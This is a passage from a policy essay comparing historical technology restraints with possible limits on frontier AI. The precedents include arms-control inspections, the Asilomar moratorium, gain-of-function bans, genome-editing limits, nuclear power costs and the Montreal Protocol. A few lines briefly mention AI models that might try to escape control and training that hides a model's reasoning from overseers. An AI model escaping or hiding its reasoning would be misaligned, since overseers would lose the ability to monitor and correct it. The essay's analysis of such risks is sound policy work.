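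After the Gulf War, weapons inspections in Iraq could also endanger Saddam Hussein. Inspectors needed to enter his palaces because they were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them, and the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. The CIA had agents in earlier inspection teams, and the office responsible for hiding the weapons programmes also ran Saddam's security. American officials took his obstruction as evidence that he still had banned weapons, when he had in fact given them up, and their mistake contributed to the 2003 war.

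Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which took years to build and were almost impossible to hide from spies. They failed to limit aircraft, because a factory that made passenger planes could soon switch to bombers. States can also be as reluctant to reveal weakness as strength. Britain resisted inspections of its forces in this period partly because they would have revealed how few supplies it had. War on the Rocks describes a similar difficulty in the 1950s, when President Eisenhower proposed that the superpowers photograph each other's territory from the air. The Soviet Union had more to lose, because its security depended on hiding its relative weakness.

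Better inspection methods can sometimes solve the problem. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" for the INF Treaty, then realised it did not want Soviet inspectors in its most secret factories. The final treaty allowed much narrower inspections. At a Soviet missile factory, American monitors used a sensor that could show whether a missile leaving the plant was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. Politics also helped, because Soviet leaders decided that inspections would embarrass their armed forces more than weaken them. In her later book, *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), Vaynman argues that a change of leadership can make arms control possible.

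Coe and Vaynman suggest that agreements are easier to reach with a trusted third party that reports only whether a country is complying, better remote sensing, and open societies whose activities outsiders can follow. Weisiger, in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, adds that countries with small arsenals find it harder to reconcile inspections with their security. This may be one reason China is reluctant to join talks, since it has far fewer warheads than Russia or the United States and loses more if a rival learns where they are.

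### How far the comparison with AI holds

AI chips are in some ways an even better bottleneck than enriched uranium. A few companies make nearly all advanced chips, while Baker notes that uranium mines and nuclear facilities are much more widespread. But uranium is easier to detect, because it gives off radiation and enrichment leaves particles that inspectors can find later. Chips leave no such trace, and millions of them are used for ordinary purposes.

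A larger difference is that the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb changes little, while the number of chips needed for a given AI capability keeps falling. If algorithmic efficiency grows sixfold a year, a result that takes 29,000 H100s today would take about 800 in two years. An AI equivalent of the significant quantity would need constant revision, and inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller groups of chips.

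The test bans worked best where explosions could be detected from far away. A large training run uses a lot of electricity, but so does a data centre that serves customers, so high electricity use alone does not show that a model is being trained. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that experts can check, and that AI has no equivalent way to detect harmful outcomes in advance. In this respect, AI research is more like designing a bomb than testing one, and no treaty has limited the design work of the established nuclear powers.

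The nuclear powers' weapons programmes also belonged to governments, which could order a test stopped without losing customers. Frontier AI belongs mostly to private companies, and the same model may write software for a bank and help a military plan an attack. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the dilemma this creates for governments, which want to limit a military technology without losing its civilian benefits. The failure to limit aircraft between the world wars is a worrying precedent.

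Private nuclear power companies accepted IAEA inspectors. Many countries feared that safeguards would put their industries at a disadvantage, so the countries with nuclear weapons volunteered to accept inspections of their own commercial plants. The IAEA said in 1998 that it knew of no proven case in which confidential information had leaked through its safeguards. AI companies could reasonably ask for similar protection, though inspections that protect trade secrets are much easier to accept than a limit on what a company can develop.

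The major powers usually limited nuclear weapons only after they had built them. The Baruch Plan, an early attempt at control, failed. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty is a partial exception. It banned nuclear weapons in orbit before anyone had put them there, but weapons in orbit had little military value. The Non-Proliferation Treaty stopped many countries from building a bomb, but it mostly restrained countries that were behind the leaders. A limit on frontier AI would have to restrain the leaders before the most dangerous models exist.

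Baker, who did most of his research as a contractor for OpenAI, is more optimistic. He argues that governments could make the main problems of verifying AI agreements no harder than those they have overcome with nuclear weapons. They would first need secure and affordable ways to check chips without exposing companies' secrets. He also argues that they should set up an incomplete system early and strengthen it when an opportunity arises, as they did with nuclear inspections. The IAEA began with research reactors, extended its checks to all declared nuclear plants, and gained wider powers to look for secret ones only after Iraq's programme was discovered.

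His argument covers only very large training runs on specialised chips, and it is weaker now that developers can train frontier models with less compute than most people expected. An AI agreement would also have to be revised faster than nuclear safeguards were. The IAEA took until 1997, six years after the discovery in Iraq, to agree on the Additional Protocol, and each country then had to adopt it. A compute limit in an AI agreement would be badly out of date long before such a process finished.

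## Moratoriums in biological research

The signatories of the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI training argued that society had paused dangerous technologies before, including human cloning, inherited changes to human DNA, and experiments that make viruses more dangerous. Biologists have paused research much faster than governments negotiated nuclear treaties, in one case within months of the first results. But their pauses covered only a few kinds of experiment, and some depended on a funder that AI companies do not have.

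### The recombinant DNA moratorium

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, producing recombinant DNA. Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford planned to put DNA from a monkey tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) traces the plan to a graduate student, Janet Mertz. Another scientist warned that the bacteria might spread cancer, and Berg dropped the experiment.

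In 1973 Herbert Boyer described a method that made such work far easier. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) reports that in July 1974 Berg and ten other prominent biologists published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would put DNA from animal viruses into DNA that could infect bacteria. The biologists also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, to write safety guidelines.

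The letter had no legal force, but *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) finds that everyone complied, including scientists who disagreed. Some Europeans suspected a trick, and one told the Swiss biologist Charles Weissmann that the Americans were setting up a "closed shop", where they would keep exploring their early results while everyone else waited. Berg recruited Europeans to help organise the conference that would decide what to do next, and almost a third of its participants came from outside the United States.

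The conference met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 and ended the seven-month moratorium. The participants agreed to match precautions to the danger of each experiment, using secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could barely survive outside them. James Watson, who had signed Berg's letter and then changed his mind, was one of three leading scientists who voted against the organisers' statement. In June 1976 NIH turned the recommendations into guidelines, which laboratories had to follow to keep their funding. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) reports that private companies followed the guidelines voluntarily.

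The moratorium delayed little work, because few laboratories could yet do the experiments. The guidelines delayed some projects for longer. They required a maximum-security laboratory for certain work with human genes. In 1978 a Harvard team therefore took its attempt to make human insulin to Porton Down, a British military research centre, where contamination ruined the experiment. The team's competitor, Genentech, avoided the rule by building the gene chemically instead of copying it from human cells. That September the company announced that its bacteria had made human insulin.

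Teams in the United States and Europe also tested the danger by putting DNA from a mouse tumour virus into *E. coli* and exposing mice to the bacteria. The bacteria proved much less dangerous than the virus. NIH relaxed the guidelines in stages, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed no prior approval. The European Molecular Biology Laboratory had built a high-security facility in Heidelberg that soon became obsolete. NIH's *Request for Comment* (August 2026) proposed replacing the guidelines with a policy that covers all biological hazards but sets lighter requirements for low-risk research.

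Local rules may even have helped the biotechnology industry. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier recombinant DNA experiments in July 1976 and adopted permanent rules in early 1977. Scheffler (2025) argues in *Asilomar Goes Underground* that such rules enabled biotechnology companies to operate around Boston, which now has the world's densest cluster of them.

### Critics of Asilomar

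The organisers of Asilomar kept biological weapons and the genetic engineering of humans off the agenda. Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015) attributes the conference's success to this narrow focus, and argues that scientists are too self-interested to settle wider questions alone. Berg later recalled that participants saw risks more readily in other people's experiments than in their own, according to Quartz. Many also hoped that self-regulation would prevent regulation by Congress.

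Blue and Hogan (2024) think the Future of Life Institute repeated these mistakes with AI. The institute held an invitation-only conference, published principles, and later called for a pause so that experts could develop rules.

These critics mostly object to who made the decisions, and a more representative conference might have chosen a longer or shorter pause. For limiting speed, it matters more that most of the scientists at Asilomar wanted to resume their research and were looking for a safe way to do it. Their success is good evidence that a profession can stop briefly, but much weaker evidence that one could accept a slower pace for years.

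### Research that makes pathogens more dangerous

The H5N1 bird flu virus has killed about half of the people with confirmed infections, but it rarely spreads from person to person. In 2011 Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin produced versions that spread through the air between ferrets, to learn which mutations to watch for in nature. Critics feared that there could be an accident or that terrorists could use the methods to make the virus themselves. The dispute led to a series of limits on this kind of work, often called gain-of-function research.

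| Period | Limit | Who imposed it | What enforced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2012 – January 2013 | Pause in experiments on the spread of H5N1 | 39 flu researchers | Their own promise |
| October 2014 – December 2017 | No new federal money for some work on flu, SARS and MERS | The White House | Control of grants |
| December 2017 – May 2025 | Government review of the riskiest projects | The US health department | Control of grants |
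| From May 2025 | Suspension, then a ban on federal funding | President Trump | Loss of grants for up to five years |

The flu researchers had planned to stop for 60 days in 2012 but waited a year while governments worked on safety rules. Both teams published their original papers during the pause, so it delayed only further experiments. The 2014 funding pause followed accidents at US government laboratories. It halted 21 projects at first, but NIH later let ten continue. The reviews that replaced it covered only three or four projects in their first few years, and in 2018 the health department approved new flu work by both Kawaoka and Fouchier.

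A stricter review policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. *NIH's Implementation of the U.S. Government Policy on Dual Use Research* (West and Bohn, 2025) describes how NIH had prepared for it. On 5 May, Trump signed an executive order that suspended the research and called for a new policy within 120 days. Officials took more than 14 months to produce one. In the meantime, NIH suspended 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to the Chinese magazine 科技导报 (2026).

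The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026) bans federal funding for work that could cause serious harm by, for example, helping a pathogen spread, evade immunity or infect new species. Researchers must declare in writing whether their project might fall under the ban. An independent board reviews possible cases and may audit up to a quarter of negative declarations.

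CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* gives mid-November as the planned date for implementing the policy, though universities have until January 2027 to set up their own review committees. In September, NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page still listed all the suspended research as paused.

Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter control of this research, told 科技导报 that the policy could be too lenient or too strict. The American Society for Microbiology warned that it would hamper the response to future outbreaks. The freeze hit tuberculosis research hardest, even though tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can treat it. This suggests that officials had trouble separating dangerous work from related but less dangerous work. AI regulators would face a similar problem if they had to separate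 capabilities research from safety research.

### Laboratories that do not need the money

A government can use its control of grants to stop research quickly without passing a law, but only where researchers depend on those grants. The July policy states that Congress would have to act to stop all dangerous gain-of-function research by American organisations. Institutions with federal life-science funding must report such work even when someone else pays for it, while institutions without that funding are only "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar checks. American grant conditions also do not bind foreign laboratories that use their own governments' money.

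In 2022, Boston University researchers combined parts of two strains of SARS-CoV-2, and the hybrid killed 80% of the mice they infected with it. When NIH asked why nobody had consulted the agency, the university replied that it had paid for the experiments itself.

The July policy also leaves out most purely computational research, even when scientists use it to design new biological agents. A ban on federal grants would do almost nothing to slow frontier AI, since the leading companies fund their research from revenue and private investment.

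### Cloning and heritable genome editing

Scottish scientists announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell. Dozens of countries have since banned reproductive cloning, which would create a child with nearly the same DNA as an existing person, but the United States has no federal ban. Governments failed to agree on a treaty because some also wanted to ban cloning embryos for research, and in 2005 the United Nations adopted a non-binding declaration instead.

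Nobody has produced credible evidence of a cloned baby. The bans are probably only part of the reason, because few people want to be cloned and the procedure usually fails. When Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2018, they transferred 79 embryos to surrogate mothers to obtain two healthy infants.

Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm so that later generations inherit the change. It became much easier after 2012 with CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen point. *Trust in Science* finds that biologists followed the pattern of the 1970s, with informal discussions, a published call to hold back, then a large conference. In December 2015 the conference's organisers said it would be irresponsible to create edited babies before researchers had resolved the safety problems and society broadly agreed.

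In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, nevertheless announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to protect them from HIV. A third child from an edited embryo was born the following year. Several foreign scientists had known of his plans, but none had stopped him or alerted the public. Chinese rules prohibited the procedure but set no criminal penalty for it, so a court convicted him of practising medicine illegally and sentenced him to three years in prison. In 2021 China made implanting edited embryos a crime.

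The case strengthened the limit on heritable genome editing. Françoise Baylis and colleagues found in 2020 that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited the practice and that none expressly allowed it. No further births of gene-edited children had come to light by the end of 2025. But the public learned of He's experiment only after the twins were born, and an AI developer that secretly broke a limit would have no reason to announce it.

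American law on edited embryos is a better model for AI than the rules on pathogens. Since late 2015, Congress has forbidden the Food and Drug Administration to consider applications for trials involving such embryos. These trials cannot legally start without the agency's permission, so the ban also covers companies that take no public money.

Biologists also had other uses for CRISPR. They could keep studying embryos in the laboratory, and companies could develop treatments whose effects patients do not pass on, such as the one for sickle cell disease that regulators approved in 2023. Investors have also shown some interest in the forbidden use. In 2025 the start-up Preventive said it had raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing could be safe.

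### Stopping before the capability exists

Many biological molecules come in two forms that mirror each other like left and right hands. Living things build proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids, and their DNA contains right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Immune systems might fail to recognise it, and the viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect it, so it might spread through people, animals and plants almost unchecked.

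In December 2024, 38 scientists warned that nobody should create mirror bacteria without strong evidence that they would be safe. Some had been working towards making them, including Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who had abandoned her project. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) estimates that scientists might be able to make mirror bacteria in 10 to 30 years.

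The warning has won wide support. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, quotes the synthetic biologist John Glass as saying that almost everyone in the field agrees with it, but adds that preventing mirror life is harder than it sounds. The US funding ban of July 2026 covers creating mirror organisms. No government had passed a law against them by September, and scientists disagree about whether a ban would be premature.

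The main difficulty is deciding where research should stop. Individual mirror molecules could make good medicines because the body breaks them down slowly. But some of the tools for making them in quantity, such as mirror versions of the cell's protein-making machinery, would also make it easier to build a mirror bacterium. A ban on only the final organism would still allow researchers to develop these tools, while a ban on the tools would hold back medicine now.

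Holding back from creating mirror bacteria has required little sacrifice so far, because no company sells them and only a few scientists had to change their plans. Restraint will be better tested if someone gets close to creating them. Governments that want to prohibit fully automated AI research are also trying to act before a capability exists, but AI companies already profit from many of the steps that lead to it.

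### A treaty without inspections

The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in March 1975, a month after Asilomar. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, and 188 countries belong to it. Members may still keep dangerous microbes for peaceful or protective work, so whether a laboratory is breaking the treaty can depend on its purpose. The treaty has no system of inspections. Nuclear inspectors can look for missing plutonium, but tracking quantities is less useful for bacteria because a small sample can grow into a large stock within days.

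The Soviet Union helped write the treaty and then secretly expanded its weapons programme. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation set up in the early 1970s. The whole programme employed tens of thousands of people. Leading Soviet biologists had persuaded the government to apply the new genetic techniques to weapons, a subject that Asilomar's organisers had left off the agenda.

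In 1979 a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk accidentally released anthrax spores, which killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and American experts argued for years about whether to believe them. Firm evidence of the wider Soviet biological weapons programme came only after a senior Biopreparat scientist defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed. Negotiators later drafted rules for inspections, but the United States rejected them in 2001, arguing that inspections would fail to detect cheating and would expose companies' secrets.

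Imperiale and Casadevall still count the treaty as a success, because there is no documented case in the past 50 years of one country attacking another with a biological weapon. The treaty may have helped by making these weapons shameful. But they are also slow and unpredictable, and can infect the attacker's own people. President Nixon had ended the American programme in 1969, partly because the country's nuclear weapons made it unnecessary. Governments would find it much harder to give up an AI model that was useful every day.

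### Do the same conditions hold for AI?

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* found only six historical cases that resembled AI, including Asilomar and Szilard's attempt to keep fission secret. Restraint was more likely when the danger was obvious, the field was small, respected scientists supported it, and governments seemed ready to step in. Frontier AI now fits this description fairly well because a handful of companies lead the field, the Hugging Face break-in made the danger more concrete, and many of the industry's best-known researchers have asked for a way to slow down.

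The small number of frontier AI developers makes a moratorium easier to maintain, but less so than the small number of biologists did in 1974. A biologist who broke that year's moratorium on certain recombinant DNA experiments would have gained little without publishing the results, and publication would have revealed the violation to everyone in the field. AI companies can profit from a discovery for years without publishing it. More developers will also be able to build dangerous models as the compute required falls.

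AI has no equivalent of NIH, which paid for much of the biological research and set its safety rules. The suppliers of chips and cloud computing have similar power over AI companies, but they make money when their customers expand. A government would have to apply the pressure to pause through law, much as Congress did with gene-edited embryos.

The largest difference from AI is the amount of money involved. In November 1974, during the moratorium, Stanford applied for a patent on the method Boyer had developed with Stanley Cohen. The patents eventually earned about $255 million. Anthropic raised more than 300 times as much when it went public, without adjusting for inflation. Biotechnology companies followed the NIH guidelines voluntarily, so commercial interest does not make restraint impossible, but those guidelines let them keep developing their products. A cap on research compute would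 at least let AI companies keep selling their existing models.

The recombinant DNA moratorium was also easier to accept because it was short and the date of the conference gave it a likely end. A short term is not enough by itself, since no major AI developer agreed to the six-month pause proposed in the 2023 letter. Amodei now wants an extra year or two for safety research, much longer than the 1974 moratorium lasted.

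At Asilomar, biologists could agree on safety steps within days because they already knew how to contain infectious microbes. They could then test whether the new organisms were dangerous and relax the rules for those that were not. AI researchers have no equivalent method for models that might try to escape, which is why Westover thinks safety cases cannot work yet. An AI moratorium that lasted until researchers agreed on adequate precautions could therefore continue for years, with companies pressing throughout for it to end.

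## Civil technologies that were slowed or stopped

Governments restricted nuclear power, supersonic airliners, genetically modified crops and ozone-depleting chemicals despite strong commercial interest in each. These cases test the claim, often made, that nobody can hold back a profitable technology for long. The results range from a worldwide phase-out of ozone-depleting chemicals to a regional ban on genetically modified crops that farmers elsewhere mostly ignored.

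### Nuclear power in the United States

American utilities took 40 to 60 months to build the nuclear plants they completed in the 1960s. By the late 1970s, the same types of reactor routinely took 150 to 200 months (Pielke 2026, *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*). Construction costs rose from about $1,000 per kilowatt of capacity to nearly $11,000 for the most expensive plants, in 2010 dollars and excluding interest.

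A utility needed one licence to build a nuclear plant and another to operate it, and the rules could change in between. In 1971 a federal court ruled in the Calvert Cliffs case that regulators had to examine each plant's environmental effects much more thoroughly. The ruling affected 88 reactors that were already being planned, built or licensed. The number of official guides to acceptable design and construction grew from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978.

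Crews building nuclear plants sometimes had to tear out finished work to meet new requirements. IFP's *Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (2023) describes the paperwork at Diablo Canyon in California. If two parts got in each other's way, an engineer had to evaluate the problem and someone had to approve a new drawing before the crew could move either part. This took days or weeks and happened thousands of times.

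Opponents could also stop a plant after its owner had paid for it. New York officials refused to take part in emergency planning for the Shoreham plant on Long Island. In 1989, after spending about $6 billion, its owner agreed to close the plant before it had entered commercial service.

Delay was expensive even when it required no extra work. If a utility spreads its spending evenly over construction and borrows at 10% interest, the interest adds about 30% to the cost of a plant that takes five years to build and more than doubles the cost of one that takes 14.

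### How much was due to regulation?

The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania led to many new safety requirements. Reactors under construction at the time had a median cost 2.8 times that of earlier plants, excluding interest, and took 2.2 times as long to build. These figures are strong evidence that changing the rules during construction was costly.

Other evidence points to management as well. *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) found that 72% of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987 came from indirect costs such as engineering and supervision. Regulation created much of this work, but workers also lost many hours to missing tools, overcrowded sites and clashing schedules. For the containment building, the shell around the reactor, Eash-Gates and colleagues tied about 30% of the cost increase between 1976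 and 2017 directly to safety compliance. IFP applies that figure to whole plants, which goes beyond the evidence.

In *Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns*, Forsyth, Larsen and colleagues (2026) modelled why a typical American plant that opened in 1987 cost $1.31 billion more than a well-run one. They attributed 41% of the difference to design and management and 22% to the regulator. But both plants opened in the same year under much the same rules, so the comparison leaves out any costs those rules added to both.

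Before the Three Mile Island accident, electricity demand was also growing more slowly than utilities had expected. Hultman and Koomey (2013) calculate that 40% of all US reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident. Utilities cancelled 48 of the 117 privately owned plants they started in the 1960s and 1970s, according to CBO's *Federal Loan Guarantees for the Construction of Nuclear Power Plants*.

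South Korea shows that costs did not have to rise so much. Its first commercial reactor, begun in 1972, cost about $3,500 per kilowatt, while reactors begun in 1997 cost $1,690. Those begun later cost slightly more. From 1984 South Korea built one standard design repeatedly, and a single state-owned company ran the programme. American utilities bought dozens of designs from four competing suppliers, so they learned less from each plant.

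Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, warn that the South Korean cost figures come from the utility and that nobody has independently audited them. Construction times are easier to check, and they support the contrast. South Korea's reactors before its latest design took about 50 to 58 months to build.

Regulation was probably a major cause of the rising cost of American nuclear plants, particularly when rules changed during construction, while weak demand and poor management explain many of the cancellations. Uncertainty about the rules caused much of the slowdown, though no regulator had set out to slow nuclear power by a chosen amount. The uncertainty was costly because a utility paid interest on a half-built plant while earning nothing from it. An AI company would suffer less from such uncertainty, since it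 can train a model in months and sell its existing models in the meantime.

The American slowdown also had little effect on countries that wanted to keep building. China generated almost no nuclear electricity in the early 1990s, but in 2025 it generated 62% as much as the United States.

### Supersonic passenger flight

An aircraft that flies faster than sound produces a shock wave, which people on the ground hear as a boom. In 1964 the US government flew supersonic aircraft over Oklahoma City several times a day for six months to see whether residents would tolerate the noise. About a quarter said they could not live with it. In 1973 the Federal Aviation Administration banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over the United States.

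The ban kept Concorde, the British-French airliner, off routes such as New York to Los Angeles. But supersonic airliners were already in commercial trouble. Congress had stopped funding Boeing's version in 1971, and Pan Am and TWA gave up their options to buy Concorde about three months before the ban took effect. Both airlines knew the FAA had proposed the ban, but they also knew that Concorde carried only about 100 passengers and burned several times as much fuel per passenger as a Boeing 747. Oil prices then roughly quadrupled within a year. Only British Airways and Air France flew Concorde commercially, from 1976 to 2003, and no airline has offered supersonic flights since.

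The ban on supersonic flight over land probably did more to discourage later designs. Because it limited speed rather than noise, a company that built a quieter aircraft still could not fly it at full speed over land. In January 2025 the American start-up Boom Supersonic flew a test aircraft faster than sound without an audible boom reaching the ground. That June, President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban and set a noise standard instead. A cap on research compute would have a similar weakness, because it would give AI companies no reward for finding safer methods.

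### Genetically modified crops in Europe

Under European rules adopted in 1990, a company that wanted to sell a genetically modified (GM) crop applied to one member country. If other countries objected, all the governments voted. Approvals stopped after October 1998, and in June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg announced that they would block new ones until the EU had stricter rules on labelling and tracing GM products. The five countries held 30 of the 87 votes, and 26 were enough to prevent the required majority, so they could impose a moratorium without passing a law.

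The moratorium ended in May 2004, when the European Commission approved a type of GM sweetcorn for import. The United States, Canada and Argentina had complained to the World Trade Organization, which ruled in 2006 that the EU had unduly delayed approvals. But the end of the moratorium changed little for European farmers, who still grow only one GM crop commercially, an insect-resistant maize planted mostly in Spain.

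Farmers elsewhere kept adopting GM crops. The area planted worldwide grew from about 28 million hectares in 1998 to 81 million in 2004, and is now around 200 million. European livestock farmers also import large amounts of GM soy as feed.

European resistance had some effect abroad. In 2004 Monsanto shelved a GM wheat it had developed for North America, partly because farmers there feared losing customers in Europe and Japan. A large market can therefore influence foreign developers, at least when they depend on its customers. In 2012 Germany's BASF moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to North Carolina, which suggests research can leave a region that restricts it. Europe could put similar commercial pressure on American AI companies, but it could not stop their internal research.

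### Ozone-depleting chemicals

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, stable chemicals that manufacturers used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 at first required only a partial cut, and governments tightened the schedule as evidence of the damage grew.

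| Decision | Requirement for richer countries |
|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | Halve CFC consumption by 1998–99 |
| London, 1990 | End it by 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | End it by 1996, with a few exemptions |

The Montreal Protocol gave poorer countries until 2010 to phase out CFCs. Its members can speed up the schedule for a chemical already on the list by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both richer and poorer countries. The change then binds all members without a new round of ratification, though adding a new chemical still requires ratification. An AI agreement would need a similar procedure to keep a compute limit up to date.

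The protocol also gave countries reasons to join. Members stopped buying the controlled chemicals from non-members in 1990 and later stopped selling to them. China and India joined only after richer countries agreed in 1990 to set up a fund to cover the extra costs of switching. The fund has since provided more than $4 billion. Every country now belongs to the protocol, and members have phased out about 99% of the chemicals it originally covered.

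Some producers violated the ban on CFCs. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and researchers later used air measurements to trace much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the discovery. Scientists could detect the increase from far away because CFCs spread through the atmosphere.

Substitutes made the CFC phase-out affordable. In 1986 DuPont, the largest producer, said it could have alternatives ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. The alternatives cost more than CFCs, so few customers would have switched without a limit. With a limit in place, DuPont could expect to sell its customers the replacements. Some of the replacements turned out to warm the climate, and in 2016 governments agreed to reduce those too.

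The United States also had good reason to act whatever other countries did. Its Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the benefits to Americans, mainly fewer deaths from skin cancer, would be worth more than a hundred times the cost. In the payoff table for AI companies given earlier, by contrast, a company that slows down alone gets the worst outcome.

Frontier AI has no obvious substitute, because customers pay for the capabilities that a limit would hold back. Substitution could work better if a limit applied to particular methods. For example, a company might replace a training method that hides a model's reasoning with one that keeps it readable, and still have a product to sell.

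### Technologies that nobody built

Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, uses examples like these to argue that restraint is common. She lists valuable technologies that people have held back for safety or ethical reasons, including nuclear energy and vaccines. For example, US regulators prohibited human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium kills about 500,000 people a year. She also thinks the economic pressure to develop technologies is weaker than people assume. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that mould could kill bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939.

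*Incentivized technologies not pursued*, by Grace's research group AI Impacts, examines three cases in more depth: nuclear power, geoengineering (deliberately cooling the climate) and vaccine trials that infect volunteers on purpose. It also lists CFCs and GM crops as plausible examples that still need investigation. *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, also by AI Impacts, describes how regulators get the blame when they approve something harmful but little credit when they approve something useful. It attributes a tenfold increase in US nuclear construction costs to regulation. Costs did rise about that much, but regulation was not the only cause.

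AI Impacts mainly doubts whether anyone could have collected the value of these technologies. For example, replacing coal with nuclear power saves lives through cleaner air, but the utility isn't paid for that benefit. AI companies can charge for their models directly, so they have more to lose from restraint.

The legal scholar Matthijs Maas has collected many more examples. His short account of the project, *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), includes radiological weapons, nuclear-powered aircraft and a Soviet forerunner of the internet. In one surprising case, English investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. His longer list has about 160 candidates, but he says many need further analysis.

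Selection bias can make such lists misleading in either direction. People remember the technologies that changed the world and forget the proposals that were quietly dropped, which makes restraint look rarer than it was. But some abandoned technologies would have failed anyway, and counting them makes restraint look more common than it was. Maas partly attributes the decline of early electric cars to a belief that petrol cars were more masculine, but the electric cars also had poor batteries, which might have been enough to cause the decline.

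Suppose, with invented numbers, that people built 80 technologies and abandoned 20. If historians remember all 80 successes but only five of the abandoned ones, the rate of restraint appears to be about 6% instead of 20%. But if 15 of the 20 would never have worked, leaving them out gives a true rate of five out of 85, which is also about 6%. A longer list of abandoned technologies would not help unless someone also established why people gave up each one.

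One way to check whether a restricted technology was workable is to see whether it made money elsewhere. South Korea's reactors and America's GM crops did, so the countries that restricted these technologies gave up something workable, but the restraint was only local. Companies around the world were already selling CFCs when governments limited them, so the Montreal Protocol is the best evidence in this section that countries can jointly give up a profitable product.

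### What carries over to AI

Three features do most to explain why some limits lasted and others merely moved the technology elsewhere.

| Technology | Military value | Ease of copying | Gain from carrying on while others stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Some, through shared skills and materials | Low | Electricity, mostly for domestic use |
| Supersonic airliners | Little | Low | Small or negative |
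| GM crops | Almost none | High once seeds are available | Better harvests and lower costs |
| CFCs | Little | High | Cheap chemicals, but fewer export markets |
| Frontier AI | High | Low for hardware, high for weights and methods | Large profits and possibly a lasting lead |

The most serious difference between these technologies and AI is military value. None of these civil limits required a government to give up an important weapon. The 1973 US ban on supersonic flight over land exempted military aircraft, and the United States kept building nuclear submarines while its utilities cancelled power plants. A government could not separate military from civil AI so easily, because the same model can serve both purposes.

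A limit also needs to take effect before the technology has spread. *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* argues that regulation can prevent innovation much more easily than it can stop other countries from copying what already exists. A limit imposed after a dangerous method leaks would therefore achieve much less. This favours limiting the leading AI developers, since followers would then have fewer new models and methods to copy.

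The gain from defecting is harder to remove for AI than it was for CFCs. A country that kept making CFCs got a cheap refrigerant and lost some of its trade, whereas one that kept advancing its AI while others paused might gain enough economic and military power to ignore any trade penalty. Governments could make defection less attractive by denying chips to countries outside an agreement, but this would work only against countries that could not make enough of their own.

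Maas adds that projects have been easier to abandon when they offered no profit along the way, had a single owner or provoked public hostility. AI companies already earn revenue from each new generation of models, and no single company controls the technology. Public hostility has grown since he wrote in 2022, judging by the local votes against data centres, but those voters were mostly worried about electricity, water and noise.

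Restraint may also need to be more complete for AI than for a technology like nuclear power. Halving the number of nuclear plants roughly halves the nuclear waste, so partial restraint still helps. AI Impacts points out that a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world. If so, a limit that stopped most developers would delay the danger only until one of the others built such a system.

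## What an international agreement on AI would have to verify

An international limit on frontier AI would have to cover every developer that could build a dangerous model, and each government would want evidence that the others were complying. How hard it is to get that evidence depends on what the agreement prohibits.

### Three kinds of agreement

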